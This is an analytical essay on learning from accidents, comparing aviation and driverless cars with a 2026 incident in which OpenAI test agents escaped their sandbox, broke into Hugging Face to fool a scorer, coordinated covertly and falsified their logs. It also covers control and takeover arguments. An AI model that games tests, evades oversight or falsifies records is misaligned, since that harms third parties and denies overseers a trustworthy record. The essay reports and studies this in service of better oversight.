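In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, Carl Macrae (2021) argues that AI needs investigators like the "tin kickers" who pick through the wreckage of air crashes. They study the whole system, from the technology to its regulator, and ask why people's actions made sense at the time. They involve everyone concerned but keep control of their findings, and they assign no blame. Macrae contrasts this with "blade runner" governance, named after the film in which agents hunt down and destroy individual rogue androids. This kind of governance looks for one deviant part or person, punishes it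 for breaking a standard and works in secret.

The Tempe crash supports much of this argument. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Replacing the operator would not have fixed the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the unwatched recordings, which only a wider inquiry could connect.

Macrae also acknowledges that investigators can achieve little when companies do not cooperate. Tesla did not respond to the NTSB's recommendations after a fatal crash in 2016, and Uber promised a safety management system within five years, which Macrae considers too slow. An investigator that can only make recommendations needs a regulator with the power to act, and both the investigator and the regulator need the full record.

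### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its usual procedure of pulling over, which dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

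Cruise's senior staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began meeting regulators. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, they meant to rely on the video to disclose it. They played the video over poor internet connections and did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

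The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars to fix the software. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Cruise could correct the fault with new software, but by concealing it the company lost the trust it needed to keep operating. Fines and penalties from three government bodies came to about $2.1 million, far less than the loss of its permit cost the company. The crash was probably not the only reason for the closure, because General Motors also cited the expense of expanding the service and growing competition.

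Cruise is a difficult case for a purely blame-free system. Regulators can protect people who report honest mistakes without tolerating false accounts, and NASA's reporting system for pilots also does not protect reports of crimes. A company that holds nearly all the evidence has to expect a severe penalty for withholding it.

### Waymo's miles and the human benchmark

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has by far the longest record of the three. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo calculated that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It puts the reduction for serious crashes at 95%, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

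To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police reports of crashes in the areas where its cars operate. They divide the number of crashes by the miles people drive there, giving more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about many minor injuries, while Waymo has to report its own, so the researchers raise the human rate, assuming that police miss 32% of injury crashes. The figures for both human drivers and Waymo include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

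Waymo has an interest in the result. If the 2026 figure uses the same 32% adjustment, removing it would lower the advantage from 82% to about 74%. That is still large, and errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain all of it. However, the comparison is with average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or in old cars.

Deaths are much harder to compare. Homendy's *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* reports 39,345 US road deaths in 2024, or about 1.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. By the rule of three, even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, the record would barely show that it was safer than average.

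Much of the crash data comes from a 2021 NHTSA order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA that day and filed the required report five days later.

The order does not cover a car that breaks a traffic law without hitting anything, so the crash statistics omit the Waymo cars that have illegally passed school buses. NHTSA opened its first investigation of those incidents because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

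### Recalls as airworthiness directives

Waymo's recalls resemble airworthiness directives because one failure can require a change to every vehicle with the same design. The affected cars all run similar software, so the company estimates in its filings that 100% of them have the defect. The May 2025 figure comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and the flooding figure from Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

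| Recall filed | Vehicles | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates and chains | New software from November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | New software in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into flooded roads | Tighter weather limits while engineers worked on a fix |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | New software in June 2026 |
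| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; fix unfinished |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Software already changed |

In four of the six cases, Waymo had changed the software before it filed the recall. Waymo owns all the cars, so it did not have to find individual owners or wait for them to visit a mechanic. This lets it act faster than Airbus could with the A320.

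The legal process is weaker than in aviation. Manufacturers usually decide on recalls themselves, although NHTSA can order one. US cars also have no equivalent of a type certificate, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In March 2026, Homendy complained that carmakers "are left to create and test to their own standards" for driver-assistance systems.

### Did the school bus fix work?

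The school bus fault came from a combination of features. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could now classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

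Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo had updated the software in all its cars by November 17. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But schools in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

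In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires somebody to see the violation. A better test would compare violations with the number of stopped buses the cars encountered.

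Waymo installed new software with no record on the road, whereas airlines that removed the A320's L104 software went back to a version with a safe record. A mechanic who replaces a cracked bearing can inspect the new one, but engineers cannot read through a learned driver's software and confirm that it will recognize every school bus in every kind of traffic. They can replay old incidents and invent new ones, but they learn only how the car behaves in the situations they try. The fix could also have side effects, as the August update did.

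### The freeway suspension

The same difficulty arose on a larger scale in construction zones. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs into closed freeway areas six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had prioritized avoiding other hazards, or both. Seven cars making the same mistake in a day is a common-mode failure, although none of these events came close to destroying the fleet.

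Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and began returning to freeways on June 25. Its cars were in eight more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, when cars entered a construction closure on Route 101. The next day, another car drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Rivers reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries.

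On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order covered only California, despite that headline. Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

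The June fix was not good enough, but it may have helped. Outsiders cannot calculate whether mistakes became rarer, because the fleet grew by about 16% between the July and November recalls and they do not know how many closures the cars passed correctly. The DMV acted without that number, withdrawing permission after a string of near misses and before anyone was hurt. The FAA failed to do the same with the helicopter route near Washington.

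### What driving makes possible

Gathering evidence and updating the whole fleet have worked well. Investigators can see what a car detected and predicted, and engineers can rerun the same scene with different software. Efforts to show that a fix works have been much less successful. Lessons also transfer poorly between companies when they concern the details of one company's software. Waymo's school bus fix doesn't help a competitor's cars, but any developer can learn from the Tempe crash to monitor its operators and keep an independent braking system.

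Failures are easier to learn from in driving because it is a limited task with public rules. Anyone who sees a car pass a stopped school bus knows it has made a mistake, and many failures happen in front of police, passengers or cameras. Human drivers also provide a benchmark. Each crash does limited damage, while the fleet accumulates millions of miles.

A company can also narrow what its system does. Waymo took its cars off freeways but kept them running on city streets, which removed the known hazard and preserved most of the service. Developers of general-purpose AI can withdraw a tool or refuse a type of request, but safe and unsafe uses are seldom as easy to separate as city streets and freeways.

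Stopping a car is usually safe, but the Cruise crash shows that a routine meant to make a car safe can injure someone. The concealment after the crash came from Cruise's staff, who gave regulators an incomplete account. The car had recorded the dragging accurately, so investigators could check the company's account against the car's data.

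## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026: investigating an AI failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Cruise's robotaxi had recorded its 2023 crash accurately, but investigators of this incident had a less reliable record because the agents had falsified some of their own logs. OpenAI also decided how much of the record outsiders could see.

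### Warnings from May onward

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for about six weeks before the attack. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists three of them. The dates of detection and disclosure come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
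| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Another team follows up an automated alert and finds related activity |
| July 5 | An outage involving the message board triggers a security incident |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the breach affected its own data |
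| July 19–20 | An internal alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, and took four more days to discover that its agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

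OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Warnings look clearer in hindsight, and people who test AI models expect some bad behavior. But all three warnings involved agents' message boards, so anyone who had compared them would have had good reason to look further.

OpenAI had lost control of agents before. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to more than 80 such cases in testing. In a letter to the company, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

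### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI's 37-page report covers events from before the attack to the days after it. The agents were being tested on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, some of which may have been impossible. The report found that the agents behaved worst when they had a problem that may have been impossible and a lot of time to work on it. Of the problems the agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the hardest 22% in the test.

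Testers can easily remove impossible problems. But this would not change how an agent responds to an impossible task in ordinary work, just as new pitot probes after Air France 447 did not change how pilots would respond to losing their airspeed readings. OpenAI said it had also improved its monitoring and was strengthening the isolation of models during tests.

Forlini notes that the report omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents. The blogger thezvi (2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contained little self-reflection about the company's decisions and safety culture. This omission is serious because a company's decisions can matter as much as the technology, as Uber's did in the Tempe crash.

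### The outside review

OpenAI also invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. The review therefore excluded the first warning in May and a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems.

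The two sides agreed on seven questions. Most were about which models took part, how the agents reasoned and worked together, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The agreement did not cover how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, or whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

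The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that about 95% of the agents used, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. The company said its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

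For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 from a broader search. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, said their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" on the last visit. The original plan had been a single two-day visit, which might have produced a misleading report.

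In the review, METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the test answers, which early accounts had said they were trying to steal. A developer that believed those accounts might simply have hidden the answers better.

The investigation was not fully independent because METR could not compel evidence. OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published report. METR says that, apart from the removals the report notes, the company removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges a conflict of interest. It worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and this influenced some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its findings.

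Jackson and Ford objected that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Their criticism is fair, but OpenAI deserves credit for inviting anyone at all. It was also far more open than Cruise had been, publicly accepting responsibility one day after finding the evidence.

### A suspect as research assistant

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Even if the transcripts averaged one million tokens each, all 1,300 would hold about a billion words. Three people reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost 11 working years to read them all.

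The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available OpenAI model that had run the other 5% of the agents. It produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. They found that it had left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was analyzing. In one summary, it did not make clear that an agent's behavior had been malicious and deceptive.

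METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. The most reliable findings are those the investigators could check themselves, such as the existence of the message board and particular passages of the agents' reasoning. Claims about what most agents were trying to do depend more on the model's judgment.

A model from another developer would not have had the same conflict of interest, though it might have made similar mistakes. Investigators could measure those mistakes by adding invented incidents to some transcripts and counting how many the model found. If they ran a model with public weights on their own computers, they would avoid giving one company's transcripts to a competitor.

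### Transcripts and flight recorders

In some respects these transcripts were far more detailed than a flight recorder's data. They included the agents' written reasoning, whereas crash investigators have to infer what the pilots were thinking. That reasoning can be incomplete, but the investigators of Air France 447 had no comparable record for the pilot who kept pulling the nose up.

The transcripts were worse in other respects. They gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them and check the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity. To find out whether any agents' transcripts were missing entirely, the investigators picked 100 messages from the message board at random and, for each one, looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote it. They concluded that they had transcripts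 for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and that these transcripts contained a bit more than 90% of what those agents did there.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. METR estimates that they falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts (over 90), so that the log showed a different command from the one the agent had run. They did this because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. All the falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

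The true share could be higher, because a perfect falsification would leave no trace. METR argues that agents capable of this would probably have left some less skillful attempts behind, and it found none. This is a reasonable argument but not proof. Agents may also have been able to change the messages on the message board, because they had gained administrator access to the system that held it by July 19, and OpenAI copied the messages on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that they did.

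AI developers could protect their records better, as aviation learned to do. Storing logs where agents cannot reach them would prevent agents from changing them later, but would not help if a log was false from the start. Crash investigators can compare a pilot's control inputs with how the control surfaces moved. An AI developer could likewise record both the command an agent appears to give and the command the computer carries out.

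Investigators may learn less from future transcripts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Blumenthal complained that the company had described the new model as "less monitorable". Safety researchers had also warned that changes in the model's design could make an investigation like METR's harder. The FAA sets minimum requirements for what an airliner's recorders must capture, but OpenAI could decide for itself how much of Astra's reasoning people could read.

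### Looking for causes in training

Even a perfect transcript shows what an agent did and the reasons it wrote down, but not what in training made it likely to act that way. The two reports contain some clues. OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in certain cases, and one of its researchers suggested that this might explain why they followed requests from the message board. According to OpenAI, unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training". But nobody outside the company has tested which parts of training were responsible.

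METR wants investigators to be able to reproduce an AI failure, as investigators at Farnborough did with the failure of the Comet airliner. In late July, just before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of the access this would require, which The Decoder summarizes. The investigators of this incident received only some of that access.

| Access METR says a root-cause inquiry needs | What the investigators had |
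|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, many slightly incomplete |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because training was outside the agreement |
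| For a still deeper inquiry, ablation tests | None |

Rerunning a model lets investigators change one condition at a time. They could give it solvable and unsolvable problems and count how often it cheats on each. They would need many runs, because an agent does not behave the same way every time. The behavior might appear only when many agents run together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board.

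Researchers could search the training data to see whether the model had behaved similarly before and earned a high score for it. They could also run an ablation test, in which they retrain the model without part of the data and see whether the behavior changes. This would be the strongest evidence of a cause, but retraining a large model is expensive, and removing one part of the training may make little difference if several parts each encourage cheating.

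METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just helped attack another company, but doing so ruled out the most direct test of what had gone wrong. Investigators could run the model again only in a more secure environment than the one its agents had escaped.

### Why California did not require a report

At a state hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Mission Local reports that a spokesperson later defended this, saying the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

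The incident fell outside California's AI law because of how lawmakers wrote it. Amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). A loss of control now counts only if it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither. The damage was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which another California Assembly analysis gives as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Deception can count without such harm, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

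That last exception makes sense because testers often deliberately provoke models into behaving badly, and companies might test less if they had to report every time this worked. But that reason no longer applies once a model's actions affect a company outside the test.

Even if the law had covered the attack, the state might have learned little from the report. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the reporting form includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of them without naming companies.

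LaRoche (2026) describes a related problem in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. The California, New York and Illinois laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. AI evidence can disappear much sooner than the Comet's wreckage, because a developer may routinely delete old logs or retire a model. A useful preservation rule would cover the logs, the model's weights, the test environment and the relevant training records.

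### A proposal for an AI investigation board

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body like the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate an incident like this one. The new body could compel documents and testimony, examine AI systems with its own staff, and bring in outside experts such as METR.

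These powers would have limits. An investigation would open only after a clearly defined trigger and would cover only the incident itself. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would lead so that a company did not face several investigations of the same event.

State and federal officials demanded information from OpenAI in the fall of 2026. California's attorney general sent it a subpoena in September and sued in November, alleging that the company had returned mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that it had not released the logs he had requested. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions for a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The FTC and Alabama sent subpoenas under consumer protection law. OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out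 over a problem every major AI company has. A court has not yet ruled on the case.

Several of these inquiries concern possible violations of the law, which can make it harder to learn from the incident. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama asked the company to identify employees who had raised safety concerns. The state may want to interview them as witnesses, but engineers who expect to be named in a subpoena may avoid putting warnings in writing. NASA removes names from pilots' reports to prevent this kind of fear.

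States could also set up their own investigations. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework that the Aspen Policy Academy, a training program, designed for Utah. A state may be able to act sooner than Congress, but if many states investigated, developers would again face overlapping inquiries.

### Secrecy, expertise, cost and speed

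AI companies have legitimate secrets. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the published version, to protect its intellectual property. A detailed public account of a breach could also help other attackers. These are better reasons to limit what investigators publish than to limit what they can see. US law takes this approach to cockpit recordings, giving NTSB investigators access but restricting public release.

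Lawsuits are a harder problem. The AI Incident Database argues that companies avoid cataloging their own incidents because a record of harm can help someone sue them. Congress could bar the use of an AI board's reports in suits for damages, as it has with the NTSB's. Companies would then have less reason to resist an inquiry, but victims would face the same difficulty as under a narrow safe harbor.

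Expertise is scarce too, and many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. An AI board could borrow company engineers for fact-finding, as the NTSB does under its party system. It also would not need an invitation to investigate, so it would not share METR's worry about discouraging future ones.

The cost would depend on how many incidents the board investigated. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. At that rate, a 60-day inquiry would use $4 million of computing, not counting staff or the retraining of any models. The board could not run an inquiry that size for each of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control, let alone those at other companies. It could reserve full inquiries for cases in which agents harmed outsiders or falsified records, and ask developers for shorter reports on the rest. But it would then have to rely on those reports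 to recognize serious near misses.

Speed may be the most difficult requirement. The NTSB expects to take about 18 months to finish its report on the 2025 UPS crash, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days after METR published its findings. METR suggests that investigators publish basic facts early and study the causes afterwards, much as aviation investigators issue preliminary reports. The FAA also grounded the MD-11 without waiting for investigators to find the cause. Doing the same for AI would require a regulator willing to restrict a model during the investigation. A final report might still come too late for the model that failed, but it could help with later models if the developer still used the training methods that caused the problem.

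## Which conditions for learning from accidents hold for advanced AI

The table compares the ten cases with the seven conditions for learning from accidents, and shows which conditions people have managed to create and which came with the technology. "Later" means that people created the condition only after the failures. The ratings are rough because most of these conditions hold to some degree.

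| Case | Bounded damage | Recoverable evidence | Stable design | Faults do not adapt | Enough exposure | Shared reports | Incentive or power to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| TWA 514 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later | Yes |
| Airbus A320 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
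| Concorde | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hijackings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Later |
| Anesthesia | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later | Later |
| Three Mile Island | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Later | Yes |
| Driverless cars | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI–Hugging Face | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

Society survived all ten cases, although the presidential commission on Three Mile Island thought that accident was already too serious to be tolerable. This tells us little about AI, because damage will look bounded in any list of accidents that people have learned from. The list can't include an accident that killed everyone who might have studied it.

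People often had to build the systems for sharing reports and imposing fixes. NASA began collecting pilots' reports after the TWA crash, and nuclear companies began inspecting one another after Three Mile Island. Anesthesiologists agreed on monitoring standards after years of high insurance premiums. The US required airlines to search every passenger only after more than 120 hijackings in five years. The power to impose a fix helps only if somebody uses it. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after its first crash but let it fly until the second.

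Machines, by their nature, mostly had stable designs and faults that did not adapt to fixes. Investigators could study a third Comet to learn why two others had crashed, and every copy of the A320's software had the same flaws. Concorde's design was just as stable, but it had made too few flights to show what a burst tire could do. Among the older cases, only the hijackers changed their behavior in response to a fix.

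Driverless cars meet most of the conditions. They mainly lack a stable design, because Waymo has to replace faulty software with new software that has no record on the road. The Hugging Face attack fully met only one condition, bounded damage. Frontier AI is closer to that case than to driverless cars, since it does many kinds of work, often with nobody watching, and developers replace each model within months.

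### The case for iterative deployment

In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a person, to arrive in one jump. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to deserve, and OpenAI says it did this when it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2. It now regards AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers learn how to make each system safe by using the one before it.

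The statement describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might test it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, promised to change the company's deployment plans significantly if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

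Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage thought the newer statement subtly favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence often arrives late. For example, investigators had no proof of what had caused the first Comet crash when the aircraft returned to service.

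OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of the method. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods did things that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

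That is accident learning on a small scale, and it seems to have worked for that model. But OpenAI published the account on July 20, 2026, a week after its agents' attack on Hugging Face peaked and a day before the company accepted responsibility for it. The new safeguards may not have covered the hacking tests in which the attack began, in which case one part of the company had learned something that another part needed.

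Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, even if the models improve quickly. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. A sepsis prediction tool that had done well in its maker's tests missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

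Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to give an AI system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also want protection outside the model, such as limited permissions, actions that people can reverse, and automatic cutoffs like those stock markets adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010.

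They acknowledge some exceptions. Competition might push companies to deploy AI carelessly, or one company might become so large that its failure would bring down much of society. They leave out military AI. They add in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they do not expect the transition to be smooth by default.

Iterative deployment is a sound way to make AI safe if three premises hold:

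- Early failures are survivable.
- Early failures resemble later ones closely enough to teach developers about them.
- Fixes arrive before the next large step in capability.

Humanity has survived every AI failure so far, which supports the premise that failures are survivable for current systems, but not necessarily for much more capable ones. It is less certain that later failures will resemble early ones. Concorde's tires failed 57 times without a serious fire, and the next failure killed 113 people. The evidence is worse on whether people will understand a failure before the next model is released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before outsiders had established what in training caused the Hugging Face attack.

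The attack also fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. OpenAI had not deployed these agents. They were taking a test when they reached Hugging Face, and no organization had decided to trust them with access.

### The case from a single critical attempt

Bostrom (2002) rejected trial and error as a way to manage existential risks, but allowed that milder events sometimes help, as when small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. Most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. Bostrom also stressed that people have to act on what they know at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, some people were concerned that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was impossible, but setting off a bomb to find out would have been reckless while the question was open.

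Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply similar reasoning to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, the central difficulty is that developers have to align an AI (make it pursue the goals they intend) before it is capable of killing them, and the alignment has to last after it becomes capable. They can never fully test their methods in those later conditions, because a failed test would kill them.

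*Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares the problem of artificial superintelligence (ASI) to launching a space probe. In 1982, engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one to fix the mistake. An AI that resisted changes to its goals would likewise prevent engineers from correcting a mistake in those goals.

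NASA lost its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked and built up in its pipes during 11 months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, had vacuum chambers to test in and understood the physics very well, but it could not reproduce the whole journey on the ground.

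These examples show that careful preparation can fail, but not how often it does. Yudkowsky acknowledges that space probes succeed more often than not. His pessimism about AI also depends on the claim that developers understand what happens inside their models far less well than NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft. He does not deny that people can learn from weaker AI, but he doubts that they can learn enough.

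Yudkowsky and Soares are skeptical of the common hope for a warning shot, a serious but survivable failure that persuades everyone to be more careful. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, they point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any failure that people survived would probably involve a much weaker system, so people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers might argue that they needed to build better AI for defense as soon as possible.

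Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, fears that it could be the last clear warning. She wrote in August 2026 that the attack felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which would start with control of the AI company. She thought that within another six months, frontier agents would probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside a developer. They could then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the systems meant to detect it.

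"More than halfway" is an impression, because nobody can measure how close a takeover is. Her argument about warnings is more convincing. The agents falsified records to fool an automatic scorer, but investigators could still spot what they had done. More capable agents trying to fool investigators would leave fewer signs. Failures could then seem rarer as they became more dangerous.

### How much practice on weaker AI carries over

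The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers the argument from a single attempt in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. People sometimes get complex technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practicing where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough for the lessons to carry over. AI developers could, for instance, catch a model attempting a takeover and study how it tried. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a related point by the AI researcher Sam Marks, that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. The clumsily falsified logs in the Hugging Face case are an example.

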